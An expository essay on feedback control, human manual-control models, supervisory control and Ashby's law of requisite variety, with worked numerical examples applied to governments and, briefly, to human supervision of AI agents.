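# Controllability, requisite variety and cybernetic models of steering a society

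## Feedback control in plain terms

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to choose a system's inputs so that the system does what somebody wants. The opening lecture of the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems* calls it "a means of getting unreliable or unstable components to behave reliably". Cybernetics, a broader programme that began in the 1940s, applies the same ideas to animals and people as well as machines. Economists, political scientists and network physicists have since tried, in different ways, to extend those ideas to whole societies. The question of how to steer a system has recently come back in a new form because AI agents now act faster than their human supervisors can follow.

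### A thermostat and a central bank

A house with a thermostat has the main parts of a feedback control system. The *state* is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the house will warm or cool. Here these are the air temperature and the heat stored in the walls. The *input* is the heater setting, which the thermostat can change. The *output* is the thermometer reading, which usually doesn't capture the whole state because it leaves out the heat in the walls. *Disturbances* are changes that the controller did not choose and may have to counteract. The University of Illinois course lists opened doors, the weather outside and the number of people in the house as examples.

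*Feedback* means choosing the input based on the output. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the desired temperature, and the difference (the error) determines what the heater does. How well this works also depends on delay and gain. *Delay* is the time between an event and the moment the response to it takes effect. The thermometer lags behind the air, and the radiators take a while to get hot. *Gain* is how strongly the controller reacts, such as how many notches the heater goes up for each degree of error. *Lecture 1* of Peet's control course at Arizona State University uses the example of a shower, where an unfamiliar user can feel how delay and gain interact. The bather is the controller, turns the knob faster the further the water is from comfortable, and overshoots by turning it too fast.

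A central bank that aims at 2% inflation runs a loop with the same parts. The state includes current inflation, the wage contracts people have signed and the inflation they expect. The input is the interest rate. The outputs are price indices and surveys (not "output" in the economist's sense of a country's production). A jump in oil prices is a disturbance. The gain is how many percentage points the bank raises its rate for each point of inflation above the target. The delay is much longer than in a house, because a rate change takes many months to affect prices.

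The textbook definitions are a little wider than this. Åström and Murray (2021), in *Feedback Systems*, include economic systems among the applications of their subject. In FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online summary of the book's first chapter, they define feedback as the interaction of two or more systems that change over time, connected so that each influences the other. This can happen with nobody in charge, and their examples include ecosystems. They define control more narrowly, as the use of algorithms and feedback in *engineered* systems. A society isn't engineered in the way a boiler is, so anyone who applies the theory to a society has to show that the parts of the loop have counterparts there.

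### The linear model

Most of the exact results in the field start from two lines:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Time is counted in steps, numbered t. The lists x(t), u(t) and y(t) hold the state, inputs and outputs at step t. A, B and C are tables of fixed numbers. A describes the system's own dynamics, meaning how much each quantity in the state contributes to each quantity one step later. B gives the effect of each input on each part of the state, and C is used to calculate the outputs from the state.

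In the house example, let each step be one hour, and let x hold the air temperature and the wall temperature, both in degrees above the temperature outdoors. Suppose that in each step the air keeps 0.7 of its warmth and gains 0.2 of the walls' warmth, while the walls keep 0.9 of theirs and gain 0.1 of the air's. Those four numbers make up A. Each notch on the heater adds 2 degrees to the air and nothing directly to the walls, so B is 2 and 0. The thermometer reads only the air, so C is 1 and 0. If the air is at 10, the walls are at 8 and the heater is at one notch, then an hour later the air is at 7 + 1.6 + 2 = 10.6 and the walls are at 1 + 7.2 = 8.2.

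Small as it is, the example already raises two of the field's main questions. The heater does not touch the walls, so can it bring air and walls to any pair of temperatures one likes? And can someone who sees only the air readings work out how warm the walls are? (Here the answer to both is yes, given a couple of hours and a heater that can also cool. With other numbers it would be no.)

The model assumes that effects add up, that doubling the input doubles the effect, and that the numbers in A, B and C stay constant while the controller acts. It also leaves out disturbances, though one can add a term for them to the end of the first line. These assumptions are tolerable for a house over a modest range of temperatures. For an economy, the assumption of constant numbers needs the most caution, because the numbers summarise how people behave, which may change.

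### Settling, swinging and running away

One variable is enough to see what delay does. Let x be the error in degrees, and let A and B both be 1, so that an error stays exactly as it is until the controller acts. The device can heat and cool. With a gain of k and a fresh reading, the controller sets u(t) = −k x(t). With a reading that is one step old, it sets u(t) = −k x(t−1). The room starts 8 degrees too warm and has been that warm for a while. These are the errors that follow, to one decimal place:

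| Gain | Reading | Step 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | fresh | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1 | one step old | 8 | 0 | −8 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 1.5 | fresh | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 | one step old | 8 | −4 | −16 | −10 | 14 | 29 | 8 | −35.5 | −47.5 |

In the top row the temperature settles. In the second row it swings forever between 8 degrees too warm and 8 degrees too cold. A gain of 1 would remove the whole error in a single step if the reading were fresh. But at step 1 the room is already at the right temperature, and the controller, still using the reading from step 0, cools it by another 8 degrees. The last two rows have the same gain, but with fresh readings the temperature overshoots a little and then settles, while with stale ones the error keeps growing.

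Åström and Murray call a loop stable if bounded disturbances give bounded errors. The loop in the last row is clearly unstable. The one in the second row is also unstable, though less obviously, because small pushes in time with the swing would build it up without limit. In this example, any gain between 0 and 2 gives a stable loop if the readings are fresh. With older readings the controller has to correct more gently. The gain must stay below 1 if the readings are one step old, below about 0.62 at two steps, and below about 0.45 at three.

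Weak corrections can also fail, because some systems run away if left alone. If A is 1.2, an uncorrected error grows by a fifth each step, as inflation might when wages chase prices. A gain below 0.2 is then too weak to stop the growth. With current readings, the gain can be as high as 2.2 before the corrections become too strong, but with readings one step old the limit falls to 1.

The other drawback appears under steady pressure. If A = 1 again and a draught pushes the error up by 1 degree at every step, a controller with a gain of 0.5 brings the room to rest at 2 degrees of error, where the correction cancels the draught. Doubling the gain would halve the error, but with old readings that gain sets off the endless swing. The usual remedy is an *integral* term, which keeps adding to the input for as long as any error remains. Åström and Murray combine it with the proportional reaction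 and a *derivative* term, which responds to how the error is changing and so anticipates a little. This combination, called a PID controller, is among the most common designs in use. Delay remains a problem, since the integral term also works from old readings.

Feedback can do harm even when the loop is stable. If a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high, a controller with a gain of 1 will cool a comfortable room by 2 degrees. Without feedback, the faulty reading would have had no effect. Åström and Murray list this among the drawbacks of feedback, along with instability and the added complexity of connecting parts of a system.

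### Wiener's programme

Engineers had used feedback long before anyone proposed it as a general theory of purposeful behaviour. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener made that proposal in *Cybernetics*, published in 1948 with a second edition in 1961. Wiener (1961) traces the work to anti-aircraft fire in the Second World War. Aeroplanes had become so fast that a gunner had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived, so Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow set out to build a machine that would predict a plane's flight path from its past movements. This was difficult because the pilot would probably zigzag once the first shell burst, so the shooting itself changed the path the gunner was trying to predict. But the pilot's choices were limited, because too sharp a turn causes a blackout, the plane takes time to respond, and people under fire tend to fall back on their training.

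The gun usually had a human operator as well, who was an essential part of the loop, and Wiener and Bigelow settled on feedback to describe that person mathematically. Wiener's illustration is a ship's steering engine, which moves the rudder until its position matches the wheel. If the correction is too abrupt and is delayed in certain ways, the rudder overshoots, the next correction overshoots further, and the mechanism swings wildly until it breaks down. So they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot and oscillate in the same way when reaching for a pencil. He immediately named purpose tremor, which is often associated with injury to the cerebellum.

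Wiener took this as significant confirmation, which seems a bit generous. It shows that a nervous system can fail the way a bad servo does, but not how much else the two have in common. The three men's joint 1943 paper argued, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that one analysis of purposeful behaviour could cover servomechanisms, organisms and intentional human action. Wiener named the field after the Greek word for steersman. In the passage quoted on *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and machine*, a page from the Kassel art exhibition documenta, he also credits James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 article on governors, the devices that hold a steam engine at constant speed, as the first significant paper on feedback.

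The book also argued that control and communication are one problem, as Wiener and Bigelow had concluded, because a controller can only act on messages about what has happened, and those messages arrive late and mixed with noise. MacTutor notes that the 1948 edition contains biting criticism of the emerging information society near its end. By 1961 Wiener thought that the simple linear feedbacks that had launched the subject were "far less simple and far less linear" than they had looked. Wiener compared attempts to extend linear methods to non-linear machines to the last days of Ptolemy's astronomy, when astronomers kept adding epicycles.

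### Bits, entropy and two kinds of bandwidth

Feedback control depends on messages. The standard measure of the information they carry comes from Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) bases this measure on the number of messages the sender could have sent. One *bit* is a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A teletype with 32 symbols delivers up to five bits per symbol, because halving 32 options five times leaves one. When the alternatives are not equally likely, *entropy* measures the average information per message. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, the sum of each alternative's probability p times its logarithm, with the sign changed. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A sensor that reports "too cold" half the time delivers one bit per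 report. If it reports "too cold" one time in ten, the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because the receiver could usually have guessed the report. Shannon sets aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, so the measure does not reflect how important a message is.

Writers use the word "bandwidth" for two different things. In everyday speech, and in much writing about institutions, it means bits per second. Engineers use it for a range of frequencies, and in control it describes the fastest change that a controller can follow or counteract. The term *control bandwidth* fits that second quantity, and *information rate* fits the number of bits per second that a channel delivers. (Shannon kept frequency and bits apart, and used "capacity" for a channel's greatest possible information rate.) A high information rate does not guarantee a high control bandwidth. A lorry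 full of hard disks that arrives once a week has an enormous information rate but is useless for balancing a broomstick. Similarly, a thick statistical yearbook arrives too late to help counteract a problem that comes and goes within a month.

### What one would need to know, and about whom

Before trying to steer a system, a controller would want to know whether the available inputs can move it to the desired state (controllability) and whether the measurements reveal its current state (observability). The controller would also want to know whether it has enough different responses for the different disturbances that may arise, which is what the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby meant by requisite variety. The remaining questions are whether the responses are fast enough, whether the messages carry enough information, and how much effort the steering takes. A system may meet only some of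 these conditions. For example, an economy could be controllable on paper but require inputs so large that no government would dare to use them.

All of these questions presuppose a controller, but it is hard to say who controls a society. The government could be the controller and the population the thing it steers. A democrat may prefer to treat the voters as the controller and the government as their instrument. Or there may be no controller, since prices and social norms adjust through feedback in Åström and Murray's wide sense without a central office that compares a reading with a target. People have more than one role. In the house, they are a disturbance because their bodies warm the rooms, but they also choose the temperature. In a society, they have both roles and make up most of the system's state.

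Even where the offices are clear, there are usually several of them. Two controllers might share the one-variable room, one aiming for 19 degrees and the other for 23, each with a gain of 0.5. With fresh readings, the room settles at 21, which neither wanted, and one keeps heating while the other keeps cooling. With readings one step old, either controller alone would settle the room, since 0.5 is below the ceiling of 1, but their gains add up to exactly 1, so the temperature swings forever. A finance ministry and a central bank could be in the same position without either making a mistake its own staff could detect.

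A thermostat's target is set from outside the feedback loop, by whoever turns the dial. In a society, people argue about the target, and that argument is part of the system itself. The outcome of one policy can change what people want from the next. Control theory can take any target as given and work out whether a particular office, with particular instruments and measurements, could reach it, but it has no procedure for choosing the target. A claim that "society" is or is not controllable means little until someone has named the office, the instruments and the goal.

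## From 1947: how fast, and how much, one human operator can control

A gunner tracking a moving target has a clear role, instrument and goal. Arnold Tustin, an electrical engineer at the British firm Metropolitan-Vickers, measured gunners during the Second World War, while Wiener and Bigelow were studying a similar control loop in America. According to a University of Cambridge history of control engineering, Tustin was already lecturing on the firm's design methods for gun controls in 1942.

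The gunner turned a handle, and a motor moved the gun. Tustin recorded the handle's movements and the error in aim, and looked for a law connecting them. In a passage that McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, quote from his reports, Tustin hoped the law would be "approximately linear", so that the theory of automatic servomechanisms would apply to manual control too. To a useful extent it was. The speed at which the gunner turned the handle depended on the error, and on how fast the error was changing, a moment earlier. Engineers still use this law, and MathWorks' *Tustin Pilot Model* is a ready-made version for aircraft simulations. With u for the handle's position and e for the error, it reads:

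du/dt = K [ e(t − τ) + T · de/dt(t − τ) ]

K is the gain, T sets how much the error's rate of change counts, and τ is the gunner's delay. Real gunners moved more jerkily than this law describes and varied haphazardly. Tustin called whatever the law left unexplained the *remnant*. He concluded in his 1947 paper that the delay limits the accuracy of aim even if everything else about the operation is ideal.

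### The crossover model

Tustin's law described gunners on one kind of gun. A British aeronautical report of 1930 had already explained that a general theory would be difficult because pilots change their methods to suit each aircraft, so a law that fits one pairing of pilot and aircraft is little help in predicting another. The American engineer Duane McRuer and his colleagues got around this by looking for what stays the same when the machine changes.

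McRuer and Krendel illustrate the answer with a professional instructor pilot, who watched a screen that displayed only the error and worked a stiff stick between thumb and forefinger. An analogue computer simulated the machine, and a random-looking signal kept moving the target. When the stick set the *speed* of the output (roughly how a steering wheel affects a car's heading), the pilot's movements were a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When the stick set the *acceleration*, as in a spacecraft with its dampers off, the pilot responded to how fast the error was changing, and the delay rose to 0.43 seconds. When the output copied the stick, the operator, this time a relatively untrained non-pilot, kept adding to the response for as long as the error lasted.

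In each case the person supplied what the machine lacked, and the two together behaved in nearly the same way. This is the *crossover model*:

Yp(jω) · Yc(jω) ≈ ωc · e^(−jωτ) / (jω)

Yp is the operator's response to a signal of frequency ω, and Yc is the machine's. Frequencies are in radians per second, with 2π radians to a cycle, and j is the square root of −1. Dividing by jω represents accumulation over time (an *integrator*), and multiplying by e^(−jωτ) represents a delay of τ seconds. The output therefore moves at a speed equal to ωc times the error τ seconds ago. This is a continuous version of the room in the previous section, where the controller worked from old readings.

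ωc is the *crossover frequency*. Feedback is strong for signals much slower than this, so the output follows the target closely, but it has almost no effect on much faster signals. The details of the operator's behaviour therefore matter most near crossover. Lu, in *Objective Evaluation of Human Manual Control Adaptation Boundaries Using a Cybernetic Approach*, found that operators are also most sensitive to changes in the machine near this frequency.

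Delay limits how high the crossover frequency can go. Suppose the error swings back and forth in a regular wave. An integrator's output lags a quarter of a cycle behind its input, and the delay adds a further lag of τ seconds, which is a larger part of a cycle when the swing is faster. If a full cycle lasts 4τ seconds, the delay also amounts to a quarter of a cycle, and the total lag is half a cycle. The correction then arrives upside down and pushes the error further in the direction it was already going. The loop multiplies a swing of frequency ω by ωc/ω, so the swing will grow if this ratio is more than 1 at the bad frequency. A cycle of 4τ seconds corresponds to a frequency of π/(2τ), and so the loop is stable only if

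ωc < π / (2τ)

Typical human delays are 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The ceiling is then between about 16 and 6 radians per second. For measured values, the standard source is a set of experiments for the US Air Force that McRuer, Graham and colleagues (1965) reported in *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems*. These are the fitted values when the target signal contained frequencies up to 2.5 radians per second:

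| What the stick controls | What the operator responds to | Crossover frequency (rad/s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the output | Size of the error | 4.75 | 0.18 |
| Acceleration of the output | How fast the error is changing | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| Speed of an output that also runs away by itself | Size of the error | 4.9 | 0.13 |

In the top row, the ceiling is 8.7 radians per second. The operators' crossover frequency was a little over half of that, or one cycle every 1.3 seconds. In the second row, the operator has to anticipate by judging a rate of change. This takes longer, and the longer delay lowers the ceiling to 4.8 radians per second.

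Operators also adjust to how sensitive the machine is. If a designer makes the stick twice as powerful, a practised operator pushes about half as hard, and the crossover frequency stays the same. Training raises the crossover frequency until it levels off. McRuer and Krendel describe these figures as the best performance one can expect from a pilot. Their participants were well trained and highly motivated, gave the task their full attention and worked in comfortable conditions, so the figures are a poor guide to a tired operator with other things to do.

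The model also gives an estimate of accuracy, the *one-third law*. If the target moves randomly at frequencies up to ωi, the mean squared error is about (ωi/ωc)²/3 times the target's mean squared movement. With ωc at 4.75 radians per second, the typical error is about 12% of the target's movement when ωi is 1 radian per second, and roughly 30% when it is 2.5.

All of this assumes that the operator cannot predict the target. McRuer and Krendel insist on random-looking signals because people soon spot a pattern and then act without waiting for an error. A driver who can see the bend ahead is not limited by reaction time in the same way as one who sees only the car's distance from the white line.

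### Where operators lose control

When a target moves too fast, an operator does best to react less. As the target's frequencies approach about 0.8 of the crossover frequency, stronger corrections begin to increase the error because they arrive after the target has moved. McRuer and Krendel report that operators do lower their gain at that point, sometimes by a lot, even though they then follow less of the signal.

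The limit is stricter for machines whose errors grow on their own. The one in the bottom row of the table doubles any error in about 0.35 seconds if nobody acts. With a delay of 0.13 seconds, a gain below 2 is too weak to stop the growth and a gain above about 11 causes growing swings. The range of workable gains narrows as the machine becomes more unstable. For an operator who responds only to the size of the error, no gain works once the error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) within a single delay. Researchers use this in a test called the *critical task*, which makes the machine gradually more unstable until the operator loses control. The point of failure measures the operator's delay, and laboratories have used it to study the effects of alcohol, amphetamines, heat, noise and enforced bed rest.

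Even a stable aircraft can become unstable once a pilot closes the loop. In a *pilot-induced oscillation*, pilot and aircraft together overshoot further and further, as Wiener's steering engine did. The risk rises when the pilot needs precision, for example near the ground, because precision calls for a higher gain. In the examples in the National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), one aircraft reaches the edge of instability at 6.17 radians per second, or about one swing a second. An aircraft that is highly prone to oscillation reaches it at 3.54, or one swing every 1.8 seconds. A pilot who flies both with the same urgency could be safe in the first and in trouble in the second. Because the instability comes from the combination, it is misleading to ask whether the pilot or the aircraft caused the accident.

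### How many bits per second?

The crossover frequency describes how fast a person can respond. Psychologists in the 1950s used Shannon's new theory to measure how much a person can decide in a given time. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick (1952) seated people in front of up to ten lamps and asked them to press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up. With n equally likely lamps, the reaction time was close to

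T = b · log₂(n + 1)

The extra 1 covers the possibility that no lamp has lit yet. Hick put the rate at about five bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. Going from one lamp to three therefore raises the reaction time from 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, and seven lamps raise it to 0.6. When people hurried and made mistakes, they gained correspondingly less information, so the rate stayed much the same.

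The American psychologist Paul Fitts (1954) applied the idea to movement. He had people tap back and forth between two metal plates as quickly as they could, and varied the distance A between the plates and their width W. He defined the difficulty of each movement as log₂(2A/W) bits, and found that the time rose roughly in line with it. Plates one inch wide and 16 inches apart give a difficulty of 5 bits, and each movement between them took about half a second. More recent tests with a computer mouse have found lower rates than Fitts's ten or so bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse and below 0.5 for a brain-computer interface.

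Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of this kind from seven decades and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their main example is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and top StarCraft players manage 10. The eyes gather roughly a billion bits per second.

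The figure of about 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. It lists listening to English at 13 but speech across 17 languages at 39, so the method of counting matters. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) states the rule that only differences that change the outcome of the task count. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not.

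The main objection is that this rule leaves out unconscious control. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the findings on conscious tasks were "airtight", but that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates. Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski developed the point in a published reply in 2025. A person walking over rough ground continually adjusts dozens of muscles, and most of those adjustments affect whether the person falls. The objection to the headline seems right to me, but it matters less when the figure is used to study supervision. The figure may badly understate the practised bodily control of a pilot in turbulence, but reading alarms and deciding which to act on is a conscious task of the sort that Zheng and Meister measured.

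These tasks also compete with each other, so a supervisor of several machines has to attend to them one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that it is "a deep mystery" why people cannot run many trains of thought in parallel.

### From steering to supervising

If a person is too slow for a loop, one remedy is to let a machine run the loop while the person sets its goals. In the 1960s Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, and his colleague William Ferrell studied how someone on Earth might operate a robot arm on the Moon. Signals take about 2.6 seconds to go there and back. With a human delay of 0.2 seconds added, the crossover formula gives a ceiling of about 0.56 radians per second, or one cycle in 11 seconds. Ferrell found that people with delayed feedback stopped steering continuously and instead made a small move, waited to see the result, and then moved again, which was safe but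 very slow.

Sheridan and Ferrell proposed *supervisory control* instead. The operator sends a goal, such as picking up a particular rock, and a computer beside the arm runs the fast feedback loop without waiting for signals from Earth. The person plans, instructs the computer, watches, steps in when something goes wrong and learns from the result. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from full human control to a computer that ignores the human. At one of the middle levels, the computer acts only if the person approves. At the next, it acts unless the person vetoes in time, so a slow or distracted supervisor in effect approves the action.

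In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what this does to the supervisor. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator must also take over when the automation fails, with skills that have faded from disuse. Taking over requires knowledge of the current state too. Bainbridge noted that process operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time.

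Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the computer makes decisions because it is faster or uses more data than the operator, the operator cannot check them in real time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. This is probably the most awkward irony for anyone with a budget, because the system's success makes the training look unnecessary.

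### How many machines can one person supervise?

In 2003 the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who worked on teams of robots, gave a simple formula for a supervisor's capacity, which they called *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long each intervention takes. Suppose a survey drone can fly for 10 minutes by itself and then needs 2 minutes of help. While it flies alone, the operator has time to help five others. The fan-out, or number of drones one operator can control, is therefore 10/2 + 1 = 6, which leaves the operator no spare time.

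The formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that the drones need help in perfect rotation. If they need it at random moments and the length of each intervention varies, some will have to wait. A standard queueing calculation with exponentially distributed times gives an average wait of nearly 3 minutes before the operator starts to help. On average, only about four of the six drones would be flying as they should. The operator would be idle for about a fifth of the time, so a manager who looked only at workload might add a seventh drone.

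Switching between machines also takes time. If the operator needs 30 seconds to recall what a particular drone was doing, the interaction time becomes 2.5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 5. Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell later extended the formula to include the time machines lose while waiting in queues and while the operator regains an understanding of the situation. A longer neglect time raises the fan-out, but the operator then knows less about each machine when it needs help. Bainbridge's argument suggests that neglect time and interaction time will therefore tend to rise together. The same arithmetic applies to supervisors of AI agents, for whom the neglect time depends on how far an agent can go wrong unobserved.

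### From a pilot to a ministry

The limit that delay puts on crossover frequency applies to any loop that acts like an integrator with a delay, including one with a government in it. A ministry might receive figures a month late, take a month to decide and then wait six months for its measures to work. If the quantity it steers accumulates in the way the crossover model assumes, this eight-month delay makes the shortest possible crossover cycle 32 months. If the ministry keeps the same safety margin as the pilots in the top row of the table, the cycle is about five years. Feedback alone would do little against a disturbance that comes and goes within a year, and a forceful attempt to correct it could make things worse.

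Faster decisions would not help much here, because most of the delay does not come from deliberation. Cutting the month of deliberation to a day shortens the limit only from 32 months to about 28. Industrial operators can be in the same position. Attwood (1969), in *The Interaction Between Human and Automatic Control*, studied people who regulate the weight of paper as it is made, a process that responds so slowly that reflexes can hardly matter. A forecast helps more than quick reactions in such cases, just as seeing the road ahead helps a driver more.

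The numbers for individual people carry over less well. A ministry has thousands of staff who can read different files at once, so it can take in far more than 10 bits per second. Some of this advantage disappears when staff have to decide something together. Twelve committee members listening to the same speaker all receive the same 13 or so bits per second. If every important decision has to go through one minister, that person's reading speed and working hours limit the whole organisation. The fan-out formula then describes the minister's position fairly well, with departments in place of machines. Neglect time is how long each department can safely go without a decision.

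The pilots' ability to adapt is the finding that applies least well to government. They reached their crossover frequencies through long practice on a machine whose properties stayed the same, where they could see the error and got a result within seconds. A finance minister might see two recessions in a career, and the second will not behave like the first. The pilot also has one error signal and no colleague who disputes the target. So one can apply the delay limit to governments with some confidence, but there is no good reason to assume that a government will find the right gain by itself, as a trained pilot does.

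## 1956 to 1970: Ashby's law of requisite variety

A ministry with up-to-date figures and quick decisions can still fail if none of its instruments suits the problem. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, expressed this idea as a theorem in a 1956 textbook. He defined *variety* as the number of distinguishable states or moves that something has, or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. His *law of requisite variety* gives the minimum number of different outcomes that a controller, which he called a regulator, must accept. The proof takes only a few lines, but most of the trouble with the law comes from a condition that people leave out when they quote it.

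### The game

Ashby imagined a game between a disturbance, D, and a regulator, R. In this version D picks a number from 1 to 12. R sees the number and picks one of three responses, α, β or γ. The table gives the outcome as a letter.

| R's response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | **a** | e | f | **b** | g | h | **c** | i | j | **d** | k | l |
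| β | f | **a** | i | l | **b** | e | k | **c** | g | h | **d** | j |
| γ | k | g | **a** | e | j | **b** | l | h | **c** | i | f | **d** |

R tries to make the outcomes vary as little as possible. The bold letters mark its best play, which leaves four outcomes (a, b, c and d). No letter appears twice in the same row, so each response can produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance. Three responses can therefore produce it for at most three disturbances, and twelve disturbances lead to at least 12/3 = 4 outcomes. In general, with r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c outcomes.

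Ashby usually worked in logarithms, where the division becomes a subtraction:

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R)

Here V(D) is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits, and V(R) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The difference is 2 bits, which is four outcomes again. R would need twelve responses to hold the outcome at a single letter.

Twelve moves might not be enough, because r/c is only a lower bound on the number of outcomes. If the rows had no letters in common, R would get twelve different outcomes whatever moves it chose. Ashby stressed that the law does not depend on experiment, since it concerns the possible arrangements of a rectangular table. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot.

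### When a few responses are enough

The proof needs the condition that no response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Plenty of ordinary situations break it. A train driver might face this table:

| Driver's response | Signal at red | Tree on the line | Door open | Flood ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | collision | derailment | passenger falls out | train stranded |
| Stop | safe but late | safe but late | safe but late | safe but late |

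With four disturbances and two responses, r/c would give a floor of two outcomes, but the driver gets only one, without needing to know which of the four disturbances has happened. Ashby allowed for such cases: if a single response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances, the floor drops to r/(kc), which in logarithms means subtracting a further log k.

Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, call this extra term *buffering*. They say the familiar strong version of the law, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general". Their counterexample is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment, although it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements.

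One new disturbance can make a single response inadequate, though. If a fire breaks out on board in a long tunnel, the driver should probably carry on to the far end, and so has to be able to tell a tunnel fire from a tree on the line.

### The regulator as a channel

The counting version treats all disturbances alike, however rare they are. Ashby's entropy version takes account of their probabilities. Write H(R|D) for the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance, and so on. Then:

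H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(O|R) ≤ H(R) + H(O)

The equality holds because both sides equal the joint uncertainty about D and R. The first inequality is the condition on the table: for any fixed response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The last one holds because knowing the response cannot, on average, make the outcome harder to guess. Rearranged, this gives

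H(O) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)]

The bracket is the number of bits that the response carries about the disturbance. It is zero for a regulator that responds at random, however large its repertoire. In this sense, a government with hundreds of policy instruments gains nothing from them unless it chooses among them based on what has happened.

Averages can also hide rare but serious failures. If disturbance 1 occurs 89% of the time and the other eleven occur 1% each, the entropy of D falls from 3.58 bits to about 0.88, and R can keep the outcome at a in 91% of rounds. The remaining nine disturbances still lead to b, c or d. If d is a bank collapse, the regulator may still be a bad one despite its high success rate.

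Shannon had proved a similar result about noise in his Theorem 10. An observer compares a noisy message with the original and sends corrections down a second channel, which must carry at least as many bits as the message loses to noise. If a line delivers 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips 1% of them, the corrections take about 81 bits per second. Ashby pointed out the parallel in his textbook and returned to the subject in 1958, in a paper later reprinted as *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1991). The regulator is the correction channel, the disturbance is the noise, and the message to protect is a constant outcome, so a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity to carry information.

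One of Ashby's exercises puts numbers on this. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at 2 bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million that complete regulation would need, and no amount of talent on the general's part makes up the difference. (If most of the manoeuvres make no difference to the battle, the general needs far fewer bits. The exercise leaves that out.)

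### Ways to meet the law

In the game with twelve disturbances, R can keep the outcome acceptable only if the number of responses times the number of acceptable outcomes is at least twelve. Stafford Beer, who later applied the law to management and government, emphasized two of the possible adjustments, *amplifying* the controller's variety and *attenuating* the system's.

A regulator amplifies its own variety by adding responses, such as a new tax band or a new kind of court order. It attenuates the variety it faces by letting fewer disturbances in, as insulation does for a house and quarantine does for a country. A tax office attenuates variety by accepting only one form, but taxpayers' lives stay as varied as before, and somebody whose income fits none of the boxes is worse off.

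Ashby was more interested in the possibility that the disturbances have less variety than they seem to. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations if they are independent, but only two if they always move together. He thought a regulator that has fixed capacity and cannot lower its standards can only hope to succeed by discovering such a constraint. Lowering the standards, so that more outcomes count as acceptable, also meets the law's requirement. Ashby called this "a somewhat trivial solution", but that may understate its importance, since governments often do it and are sometimes right to.

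The remaining option is to use many regulators instead of one. Suppose ten rooms can each be too warm or too cold. A central office that sets all ten heaters needs 1,024 different instructions, while ten thermostats can do the same job with two settings each. The total variety is 10 bits either way, so local control still obeys the law, but it supplies the variety where the disturbances arise. This works because the rooms barely affect each other. Without the walls, the thermostats could end up heating and cooling against one another. Ashby similarly wrote in 1958 that a team of n people might have n times the capacity of one person, but only if it was organised efficiently.

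### Choosing a regulator instead of regulating

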